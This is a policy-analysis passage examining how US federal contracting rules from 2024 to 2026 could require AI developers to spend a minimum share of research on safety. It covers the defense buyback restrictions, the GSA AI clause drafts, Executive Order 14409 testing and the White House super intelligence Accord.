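In January 2026 President Trump used defense contracts to influence how contractors spend money that the government had not earmarked. Executive Order 14372, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (Trump, 2026), restricts what underperforming defense contractors may pay their shareholders. It opens by citing the President's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, without naming the Procurement Act or any other statute.

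The order requires the Secretary of War to identify contractors that perform badly. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists the grounds, which include producing too slowly, giving government work too low a priority and investing too little of the company's own capital in production capacity. A contractor identified this way would have to stop buying back stock and paying dividends until it had fixed the problem.

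The Secretary also had 60 days to ensure that new contracts and renewals contained matching clauses, which prohibit buybacks and other payouts during periods of underperformance. According to McDermott's *Defense contractors face ban on stock buybacks and dividends*, the clauses must also require companies to tie executives' bonuses to on-time delivery and higher production, not to short-term measures such as free cash flow. Pillsbury adds that the order raises the possibility of changing a securities rule that shields companies from liability when they buy back their own shares.

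The order bars one use of a contractor's cash but does not direct how the contractor spends the money it keeps. It relies on the company to invest more of that money in production. A comparable AI order might bar a developer whose model had failed in government service from making payouts until it corrected the fault. The government could easily explain the connection to economy and efficiency, since poor performance on a federal contract would trigger the penalty. But the order would come too late to prevent the failure, and a developer with no record of trouble could still spend as little on safety as it liked.

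The law firm Reed Smith soon pointed out that the order did not define its key terms or set measures of performance, and that it might discourage some companies from defense work. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought Congress would have to put the policy into law. Otherwise, he predicted in Breaking Defense's *Reed* (2026), "they'll go into court."

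In June 2026 his committee approved a much broader version, Section 815 of the Senate's defense bill, which would apply to contracts signed from June 15, 2027. Mayer Brown's *Senate NDAA Would Impose Sweeping New Restrictions on Stock Buybacks and Dividends* (2026) explains that every company selling to the department would have to agree not to pay dividends or buy back its listed shares or those of a listed parent. The ban would apply regardless of the company's performance. It has no minimum contract size and no exception for commercial products or small businesses, but it does not extend to subcontractors.

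A company could get a waiver by winning approval for a plan of "qualifying defense investments". These include new production capacity, machine tools, worker training, stocks of critical materials and applied research that directly supports defense programs. Research counts only if the government does not reimburse it. The Senate bill's waiver comes closer to a safety research floor than anything in the IR&D rules, because it would reward a contractor for spending its own money on a kind of research the government wants. However, the waiver sets no percentage, and a contractor could qualify by buying machine tools and doing no research.

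The Secretary would have to set up a continuing review within 30 days of the bill becoming law, and a company that received a notice of violation would have 15 days to submit a remedy approved by its board. The department could suspend payments, withdraw the waiver or find the company unfit for new contracts. The section would expire on January 1, 2031.

More than 40 trade associations asked Senate leaders in July to remove the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) measure restricting defense contractors' stock buybacks. They argued that it would apply to companies with very little defense business, hurt employee-owned firms that rely on distributions, and set a troubling precedent for federal intrusion into corporate governance. The Aerospace Industries Association warned that the limits would discourage investment and new entrants, according to Jamison (2026), in *Senate Panel Advances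 NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*.

The complaint about small amounts of defense business matters most for AI. A shipbuilder that depends on Navy contracts has little choice but to accept the condition, while a software company that earns 1 percent of its revenue from the department could refuse it. Some developers could also accept the Senate's condition without giving anything up, because a young company may pay no dividends and have no listed shares. The condition would restrict a large public company such as Microsoft, which returns cash to its shareholders and also sells AI.

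The House passed its defense bill without a matching section after floor attempts to add one failed, so House and Senate negotiators have to settle the difference. Mayer Brown thought in July that the negotiators might well narrow the section instead of dropping it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying on the bill in October, when it sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees.

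The Senate section's supporters say the President's order is already working. *Lee, Warren Urge Pentagon to Codify Trump's Successful EO* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mike Lee, compares the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics together cut buybacks and dividends from $4.2 billion to $2.7 billion, or about 36 percent. GE Aerospace raised its buybacks from $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion.

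The order plausibly caused much of the drop, because four large companies changed course within weeks of a public threat from their main customer. But Senators Lee and Warren were defending legislation they had sponsored, and a comparison of two quarters cannot rule out other causes. Their figures also do not show whether the $1.5 billion went into factories or research or stayed in the bank. For a safety research floor, where the money went matters most, because stopping a company from spending on one thing does not ensure that it spends more on another.

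### Developers that sell at a fixed price

The IR&D rules give the government influence roughly in proportion to what it pays, which is a small share of an AI developer's costs. Suppose the hypothetical developer's $200 million federal contract accounts for 1 percent of its costs, and the government reimburses the costs of that contract. The contract's share of the $10 billion research budget would be 1 percent, or $100 million. If the government adapted the chief executive's test to safety, the developer would need $100 million of relevant safety research to be reimbursed for that share in full. It already spends $300 million on safety research, so it would not have to change anything.

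The developer would probably have no research costs to recover from the government, because agencies buy most AI at a fixed price. The defense reporting rules also exclude fixed-price contracts without cost incentives.

In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress exempted "nontraditional" defense contractors from the FAR's cost principles and the Defense Department's requirements for business systems. Federal News Network's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules* reports that the exemption could cover more than 90 percent of the defense industrial base. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* explains that large commercial revenue does not disqualify a company. A frontier developer could well qualify, even if it did some research for the department.

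The government could still buy this kind of influence. It pays 40 percent of the radar maker's research costs. Covering the same share of the extra $700 million that the hypothetical developer would have to shift to safety would cost $280 million a year, more than the developer's entire federal contract.

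## Federal rules for buying AI

An agency that buys AI at a fixed price has little influence over the seller's research costs, but it can attach terms to the sale. Since 2024 the White House and the agencies have written several sets of terms for AI. Most govern the product, for example by requiring truthful answers, and a few also govern how the company develops it. A minimum share for safety research would apply earlier still, to what the company chooses to study, so a developer could breach it even if every model it sold worked perfectly.

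### White House memoranda on using and buying AI

In September 2024, President Biden's budget office issued memorandum M-24-18 on buying AI. It focused mostly on AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and it encouraged agencies to ask vendors how they had trained and tested their models. It began to apply to new solicitations in March 2025, and President Trump's budget office replaced it on April 3.

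The replacement consisted of two memoranda. M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. Before an agency uses AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions on benefits, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. M-25-22 covers buying and tells agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, avoid depending on a single vendor, and favor American AI. When the White House (2025) announced the memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

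These memoranda mainly govern the product and the government's data. They affect development practice through the documentation that agencies request from vendors. A vendor that disclosed weak testing would still have met the request, although the agency might then buy from someone else.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures that officials can use. A research floor would need a similar document specifying which projects count and what records contracting officers should request.

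### The "unbiased AI" principles

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires any large language model (LLM) that an agency buys to follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

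The second principle also applies to developers, who may not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. An agency cannot fully check compliance from the model's answers, because the rule depends on what the developer intended during training. The order therefore regulates how models are developed as well as the product. It does not require developers to do any research on bias, and it directs OMB to give vendors latitude in how they comply.

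OMB carried out the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum relies on disclosure. At a minimum, an agency should obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask what the developer did during training and how it tested for bias. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their procurement policies, and the memorandum excludes LLMs that a contractor uses only incidentally for administration, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

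Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. Self-evaluation had already worked badly for defense contractors' cybersecurity, and ideological neutrality is harder to check because it has no standard like NIST SP 800-171.

### From principles to enforceable terms

The Department of Energy (2026) put the principles into an acquisition letter and a contract clause in May. The clause makes compliance material to payment and applies to subcontractors at every tier. If a software company resells a developer's model to one of the department's laboratories, the developer can therefore take on the duty to comply without signing anything with the government.

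The payment term is meant to support claims under the False Claims Act, although under the Supreme Court's decision in *Escobar*, labeling a requirement a condition of payment is not decisive on its own. A vendor would be most exposed if it gave the department a false account of how it trained the model. It would face less risk over a model that gave some slanted answers, because people can honestly disagree about what counts as slanted.

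The Pentagon left more to its buyers. Its pricing and contracting director, John Tenaglia, issued guidance on October 20, 2026, which Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. Three templates accompany the memo:

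- an internal form for choosing how much transparency the purchase requires
- solicitation language telling vendors what documents to submit
- contract language for the statement of work

The department must get enough information to judge whether a model follows the principles, but the guidance acknowledges that how much a vendor can supply depends on its relationship with the developer. A reseller may know little more than the developer publishes. Checking a developer's research share would be even harder, because developers usually publish less about their budgets than about their models.

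National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ties contract termination to a company's pattern of conduct, so officials can consider more than a defect in one system. Repeatedly weakening guardrails without telling customers would fairly easily count as such a pattern. A low safety budget would be harder to treat as misconduct, since no rule specifies how large the budget should be. A termination rule also applies only after the fact, and a company can avoid termination without changing how it divides its research resources.

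### Three versions of one clause

The most detailed rules come from the General Services Administration (GSA). Agencies order many commercial products through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts with terms agreed in advance. An AI clause in those contracts would cover the ordinary AI subscriptions that many older procurement rules miss. The law firm Alston & Bird says GSA also intended the clause for other government-wide contracts, including OASIS+, which covers professional services.

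GSA published its first draft of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026 and allowed two weeks for comments. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the agency planned to add it to all new and existing Schedule contracts in its next mass update. Companies objected strongly, and GSA delayed the rollout and extended the comment deadline to April 3. It published a revised draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3.

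GSA released the final text in late September as a class deviation, effective October 19. Contracting officers could use it immediately and could decide whether to add it to existing contracts. A class deviation can in theory be quick, but this one took more than seven months, and GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking. A research floor would be more controversial, so adopting one would probably take at least as long.

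The clause changed considerably between versions:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | AI capabilities in general | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Duty concerning the model's answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI follows the unbiased AI principles | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to build it for accuracy and objectivity |
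| Suppliers | The contractor answers for any outside AI provider | Separate terms for four roles in the supply chain | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a failed system | All reasonable costs | Capped | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

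The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), could have worked against some safety measures. It would have given the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Venable linked this wording to the dispute that led the Department of War to exclude Anthropic. The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", so a developer that had added a filter against requests it considered dangerous might have had to remove it for government users. GSA specified that vendors would not have to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the June draft narrowed the license.

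### The duty to train the model carefully

The final clause requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it answers factual questions with accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty (quoted in Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Configuring the model is the easiest of the three to do for a single customer, for example by changing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

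The word "train" is more demanding because, by the time an agency orders a finished model, the developer has already done most of the training, usually for a product that it also sells to companies and the public. A developer that plans to seek federal contracts therefore has to consider the clause while building the model, so a term in a small government contract can influence a product that millions of private customers use.

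The earlier drafts also covered development. In March, GSA proposed that contractors make commercial efforts to ensure that the AI "is developed and monitored" according to the unbiased AI principles. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the June draft dropped the reference to commercial efforts, so contractors would have had to ensure the result. This was the only area where the firm found the June draft stricter. The final clause again requires effort.

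A contracting officer and a developer could disagree about how much effort is reasonable. Suppose the hypothetical developer, with its $10 billion research budget, spends $5 million on additional training to reduce false statements. Its model still makes errors, and a rival that spent $50 million has a more accurate one. The officer could argue that $5 million was too little. The developer could reply that it made a serious attempt and that the clause contains no spending standard. Even matching the rival's $50 million would take just 0.5 percent of the developer's research budget.

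Factual accuracy is also a small part of what safety researchers study. Training a model to admit uncertainty may make it more honest, but it does not show whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A developer could fully meet the duty with engineers from its product team.

The March draft came closer to requiring continuing research. It would have required contractors to make commercial efforts to run "continuous improvement processes" for detecting and reducing bias, unreliable answers and illegal content, including regular checks against verified facts. But the draft did not say how many people should do this work, so a single team could have met the requirement even at a very large company.

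A provision on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, may prompt some new technical work. As the technology writer Law Zava describes it in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the contractor must summarize the system's intermediate actions and the sources it retrieved, to the extent that the system records them. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can use its best efforts to develop it and offer an alternative in the meantime. The clause acknowledges that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Producing a faithful explanation is an open problem in safety research, and GSA did not ask vendors to work on it.

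### Notice, testing and suspension

The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioral constraints, materially increases bias, or makes its answers less truthful or its performance worse. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. Zava points out that the seven days run from identification, so the government may hear about a change after it has taken effect.

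This part of the clause is the most plainly about safety, but it concerns the deployed model. If the developer moves half its safety researchers to a new coding product, the model the agency is using does not change, so the developer has nothing to report. A year later, a successor model may have poorly understood weaknesses, and the developer may fail to identify them because it no longer has the researchers who would have looked for them.

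The government can also run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. According to Zava, the government can test the system as configured for its own users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools. Under the March draft, the government did not have to disclose its test questions or methods, which would have made it harder for vendors to prepare for a particular test instead of improving the model. These tests apply to a product under contract, while the voluntary testing framework of June 2026 covers models before release.

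Testing may influence research more than the training duty does. If agencies regularly ran difficult safety tests and stopped buying models that failed, developers would have a commercial reason to fund research that helped them pass. They could choose the cheapest way to pass, and the government would not have to decide which projects counted as safety research. But developers would concentrate on problems that can already be tested, while much of the case for a minimum research share concerns problems that have no good test yet.

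The final clause lets the government suspend use of the LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance issues. An official worried about a model therefore does not have to wait for the vendor to breach the contract, but, as with termination, the agency then has to manage without the model. If the vendor initiates a replacement, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model before it withdraws the old one, for 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor.

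### Where the duties stop

GSA exempted contractors' internal use of AI, unless the government receives or accesses the tools or the contracting officer specifies otherwise. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the clause "self-deleting" in such cases, meaning it drops out of the contract automatically. Without the exemption, an engineering firm that uses a chatbot to draft its staff newsletter would have had to document the chatbot for the government.

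The exemption makes sense for the engineering firm, but for a frontier developer it also covers much of the work that a research floor would apply to. A developer that runs thousands of copies of its own model to design experiments and write code is using AI internally, and the clause does not distinguish between copies working on safety and copies working on making the next model more capable. A drafter who added a research floor to this clause would have to override the exemption.

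The final clause also covers fewer companies in the supply chain than GSA first proposed. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft would cover developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might not be party to the main contract. Jenner & Block added that some AI providers might not know they were supporting federal work. Under the final clause, the contractor passes the terms only to subcontractors that both handle government data and design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM for the purchase.

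GSA thus adopted much the same principle as the defense cybersecurity clauses, which place duties on the companies that handle the government's data. Suppose an integrator downloads an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters are public, and runs it on its own servers for an agency. The developer never sees the government's data, so the terms do not apply to it, although it is the only company that trained the model. The integrator must make reasonable efforts to train and configure a system it did not build. It can adjust the model or choose a better one, but it has no control over the developer's research.

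The Energy Department's clause would be a better starting point for a minimum safety research share in this respect, because it applies to subcontractors at every tier. But it might discourage developers from letting resellers offer their models to the government at all.

### Objections to the drafts and GSA's response

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other large technology companies had major objections, including to the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", which is close to what GSA then did.

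Trade associations focused on what their members could carry out. BSA, which represents software companies, called the unbiased AI requirements infeasible and wanted GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers. It argued that a company that only provides a service built on someone else's model probably could not comply. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) welcomed the June draft's narrower license and protection for contractors' intellectual property, but it called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked for a phased start.

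BSA's proposal would have placed the duties on the companies best able to change how a model is trained. Nvidia's would exempt developers that never handle government data. GSA leaned toward Nvidia's approach, which reduces the burden on companies far removed from the sale but gives the clause less influence over how models are developed. A minimum safety research share would have to follow BSA's approach, because it would apply to developers whether or not they handle government data.

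Four civil-liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn, jointly objected to the unbiased AI requirements. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, said that the government should test models for bias, but that nobody could be sure what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared officials might label whatever they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor.

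GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the changes. She thought they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually, though GSA had limited room to change it because the executive order still applies. GSA also adopted a test close to the one she had proposed for which records of the government's AI use deserve protection, such as those that reveal how an agency works.

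The revised clause still requires contractors to provide documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles if the government asks, and the government keeps the right to test for ideological content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a better balance but warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly and pressure a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

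GSA was able to soften the truthfulness duty from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" because a vendor that tries hard will usually build a more truthful model. If GSA softened a research floor in the same way, a developer spending 3 percent on safety research could make efforts for years without reaching the floor. But a company can control its spending far better than it can control everything its model says, so it would have a weaker case that the duty is technically impossible.

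McSherry's objection to vague terms would apply fully to a clause on safety research. "Safety research" could mean preventing cyberattacks to one administration and removing political bias to the next. If the clause let the contracting agency define the term, officials could favor research they liked.

### How a research term could enter the clause

GSA planned to add the final clause to Schedule contracts through Refresh 34, an update scheduled for November 6, 2026. It is unclear whether that update included the clause, and therefore how many vendors the clause now binds. The deviation has applied to new GSA solicitations and contracts for LLM products since October 19.

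M-26-04 appears to remain OMB's main instruction on the content of these purchases, and the Pentagon was still implementing it in late October. A newer memorandum could change the contracts quickly. GSA (2026) says in the memo supporting its class deviations that a deviation may add language required by an executive order or an OMB memorandum. GSA could therefore use a class deviation, as it already has for AI, to carry out a White House instruction to adopt a research floor.

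The federal AI purchasing rules from 2024 to 2026 do not appear to set a minimum share for any kind of research. The duty to design and train a model carefully affects work a developer does long before the sale, and agencies can ask for documents about that work. But a developer could answer all those requests truthfully without revealing how many of its researchers work on safety.

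## Frontier AI commitments that purchasing could make binding

GSA's AI clause and most other federal AI terms apply to the government's data or the model an agency buys. Two voluntary schemes from 2026 cover more of a frontier developer's operations. One gives the government early access to powerful models whether or not an agency plans to buy them, and the other concerns the company's safety staff, auditors and board. Neither is a contract term today, but agencies could write either into their contracts.

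### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The government was testing frontier models before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Tillipman notes that the Commerce Department has had public agreements since 2024 to evaluate OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments.

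The order adds a formal label, "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models receive it, using classified benchmarks that officials develop. A developer can ask for that decision while it is still building the model. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It also helps choose those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The label means that the model is capable enough to need special handling, not that the government has approved it.

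An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. The White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The President signed the shorter version twelve days later. Its text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of that summer.

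The hypothetical developer could submit every model it builds and still spend 3 percent of its research budget on safety. The framework measures what a model can do and does not require a developer to show how much research went into making it safe.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses the President's new term for AI. An order he signed the same day told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*

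Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
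- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Accord's text, as reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), mentions neither research spending nor federal contracts, but states that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

On December 3, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold board committee meetings by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The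 White House's list of participants, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, includes SpaceX instead of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies.

These commitments apply to the whole company, but they are cheap compared with a safety research floor. If the hypothetical developer spent $30 million a year on the internal team and the auditor, that would be 0.3 percent of its research budget, and some of it would pay for routine monitoring that might not count as research.

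The Accord could still make a floor easier to enforce, because the developer would already have an outside auditor and a board committee to report to. A contract could add the safety share to the auditor's checks. The auditor would then need the company's research accounts and a definition of safety research, and the Accord provides neither.

Tom Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If an agency copied the Accord into a contract unchanged, it would enforce minimum standards that the developer had set for itself. The agency could at least check whether the team, the auditor and the committee exist.

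### Three routes from a voluntary scheme to a requirement

Tillipman argues that the government can make the testing framework compulsory for its suppliers without licensing power. Unlike an ordinary customer, it writes the purchasing rules and controls who may sell to it. The main frontier developers already sell to agencies and want to sell more. In her view, contractors will fight hard over terms but rarely stop selling to the government.

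Congress could pass a statute telling agencies what they may buy, or it could regulate developers directly rather than through contracts. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety information and would provide for independent verification. If Congress passed such a law, a president would have less need to use purchasing, although a contract clause could use the law's definition of which developers are covered.

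The second route is formal executive action, in which a presidential order goes through OMB and becomes a FAR clause or a deviation. The "unbiased AI" principles went from an executive order to an Energy Department contract clause in about ten months.

A third route is for individual agencies to act without a general rule. An agency can give credit in a solicitation to developers that take part in government testing, and a contracting officer can consider participation when deciding whether a company is fit to hold the contract. A main contractor can require its AI supplier to take part as well. This route is the fastest, but it is the hardest for outsiders to see or challenge because the terms are scattered across thousands of purchases.

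Most agencies cannot assess a frontier model's hacking abilities themselves, so they have a practical reason to rely on government testing. Officials also don't want to be blamed for choosing a model that later causes a major cyber incident, and a completed evaluation can help them justify their choice. In March 2026 the Commerce Department's testing center agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform through which agencies try out AI.

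The informal route would be much less effective for a safety research floor. Under the minimum-needs rule, an agency could justify asking for a tested model far more easily than asking for a minimum research share. Tillipman thinks officers may consider participation in testing where it bears on matters such as security or performance. A research share bears somewhat on both, but only over several years and across many products. A floor would probably need a statute, or a presidential order that could pass the nexus test.

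### Minimum condition or scoring advantage

Tillipman distinguishes two forms of purchasing preference. One, which she calls a floor, is an eligibility condition that a bidder passes or fails. The other, a "discriminator", is a scoring preference that gives a bidder a better technical rating or makes it look less risky.

She argues that a discriminator, which earns bidders points, is often more powerful at first than a floor, which every bidder must meet. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and awards 5 points for taking part in government testing. When two models are otherwise about equal, neither developer can risk giving up those points, so both take part even though testing is optional. Once every serious bidder takes part, the agency can make testing compulsory without losing a vendor.

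That sequence depends on participation requiring little of developers. A developer that submits a model for testing gives up some staff time and perhaps a few weeks, while the hypothetical developer would have to move $700 million a year to earn points for a 10 percent safety share. Lichtenberg estimated in 1988 that each dollar of competitive contracts led to 54 cents of extra research. At that rate, the developer's $200 million contract would lead to about $108 million. The estimate is only a rough guide because it is old and covers research of all kinds, but it suggests that most developers would forgo the points.

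A smaller step might work better. Raising the safety share by one percentage point would mean moving $100 million, which is within that range, so an agency could give credit for each point of improvement instead of reserving it for companies that reach 10 percent. The increases might not continue, though, because each one costs the developer another $100 million a year while the contract stays the same size.

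### What section 508 and FedRAMP changed

Tillipman's model for the statutory route is section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Congress enacted the section in 1986, but it had little force until Congress rewrote it in 1998, and enforceable standards took effect in 2001. The law does not govern how software companies design the products they sell to private customers.

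Vendors that wanted federal business had to document how well their products met accessibility standards, and many now use a common template. According to Tillipman, other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same documents. Vendors then found it cheaper to make their ordinary products accessible than to maintain separate federal versions.

Her account of how a purchasing rule can spread is believable, but she gives no figures for how many products changed. The documents are also weaker evidence than they seem, because vendors usually write them about their own products. Section 508 is good evidence that a federal standard can become a common commercial credential. It is less clear how much of the improvement in commercial software came from federal purchasing rather than other disability laws and customer demand.

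Her example of a policy that became a requirement is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB created in December 2011. FedRAMP gives agencies a common security baseline for cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis. It soon became a practical condition of selling cloud services to the government, and Congress put it into law in December 2022.

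Executive Order 14409 is only partly comparable to FedRAMP, which was an instruction to federal buyers from the beginning. The 2026 order leaves participation to the developer and does not make testing a condition of sale. To require testing, officials would have to add an instruction to buyers.

FedRAMP also provides mixed evidence on whether federal requirements improve the products vendors sell to everyone. Amazon and Microsoft have built separate clouds for government customers, so some of the security work done for agencies stays in the government version, much as it does in a defense contractor's enclave. A vendor is more likely to upgrade its ordinary product when a second version would cost more than the upgrade.

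Tillipman also cites CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, as a policy that grew into a requirement, but the department suspended the move to outside assessments within three weeks of her essay. Agencies can evidently relax purchasing requirements even after years of rulemaking.

In all these cases, the buyer wants what the rule requires. A university that buys accessible software can serve more of its students, and a bank that uses a secure cloud is less likely to lose its customers' records. Neither benefits as directly from a developer's research share, so private customers are unlikely to spread a federal floor by asking for the same percentage. They would not need to if the floor applied to the whole company, since a developer cannot keep a separate research budget for its government customers.

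### The denial of a licensing aim and the secret benchmark

The present administration has repeatedly said that it does not want to regulate AI developers. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order alongside the President's efforts to remove AI rules. When the administration unveiled the Accord, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

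These statements make a safety research floor politically unlikely under this president, but they would probably not help a developer much in challenging one in court. The June order states that it does not create a license requirement for developing or releasing a model, and a developer that loses a federal contract can still do both. The order also states that it creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue based on the licensing disclaimer alone. Tillipman thinks the disclaimer can even be sincere, because federal purchasing would put the pressure on developers that the order does not.

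Secrecy is a more serious objection. Officials had until August 1 to finish the benchmarks and the voluntary framework, but Spencer Fane reports that no framework had been publicly confirmed by then. Two days later, five senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict models and how a company could challenge a decision. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the new process could influence how companies develop AI, even though many details were confidential. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to publish the framework.

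If agencies made the NSA's label a factor in contract awards, a developer could lose business under a standard it had never seen. It could protest the visible terms of a solicitation, but Tillipman doubts it could also challenge the classified benchmark behind them. She accepts that the test questions should stay secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She proposes that the Commerce Department's testing center publish the general method, that accredited outside assessors run the tests, and that the NSA's threat information be confined to a classified annex.

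A research floor could not work with a secret standard, because a developer cannot honestly certify that 10 percent of its research went to safety unless it knows which projects count. The reason for secrecy is also weaker, since a published definition would not reveal any attack methods. Developers could use the definition to describe a doubtful project so that it qualified, but an auditor could at least dispute that description openly.

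### Anthropic's promise of computing power

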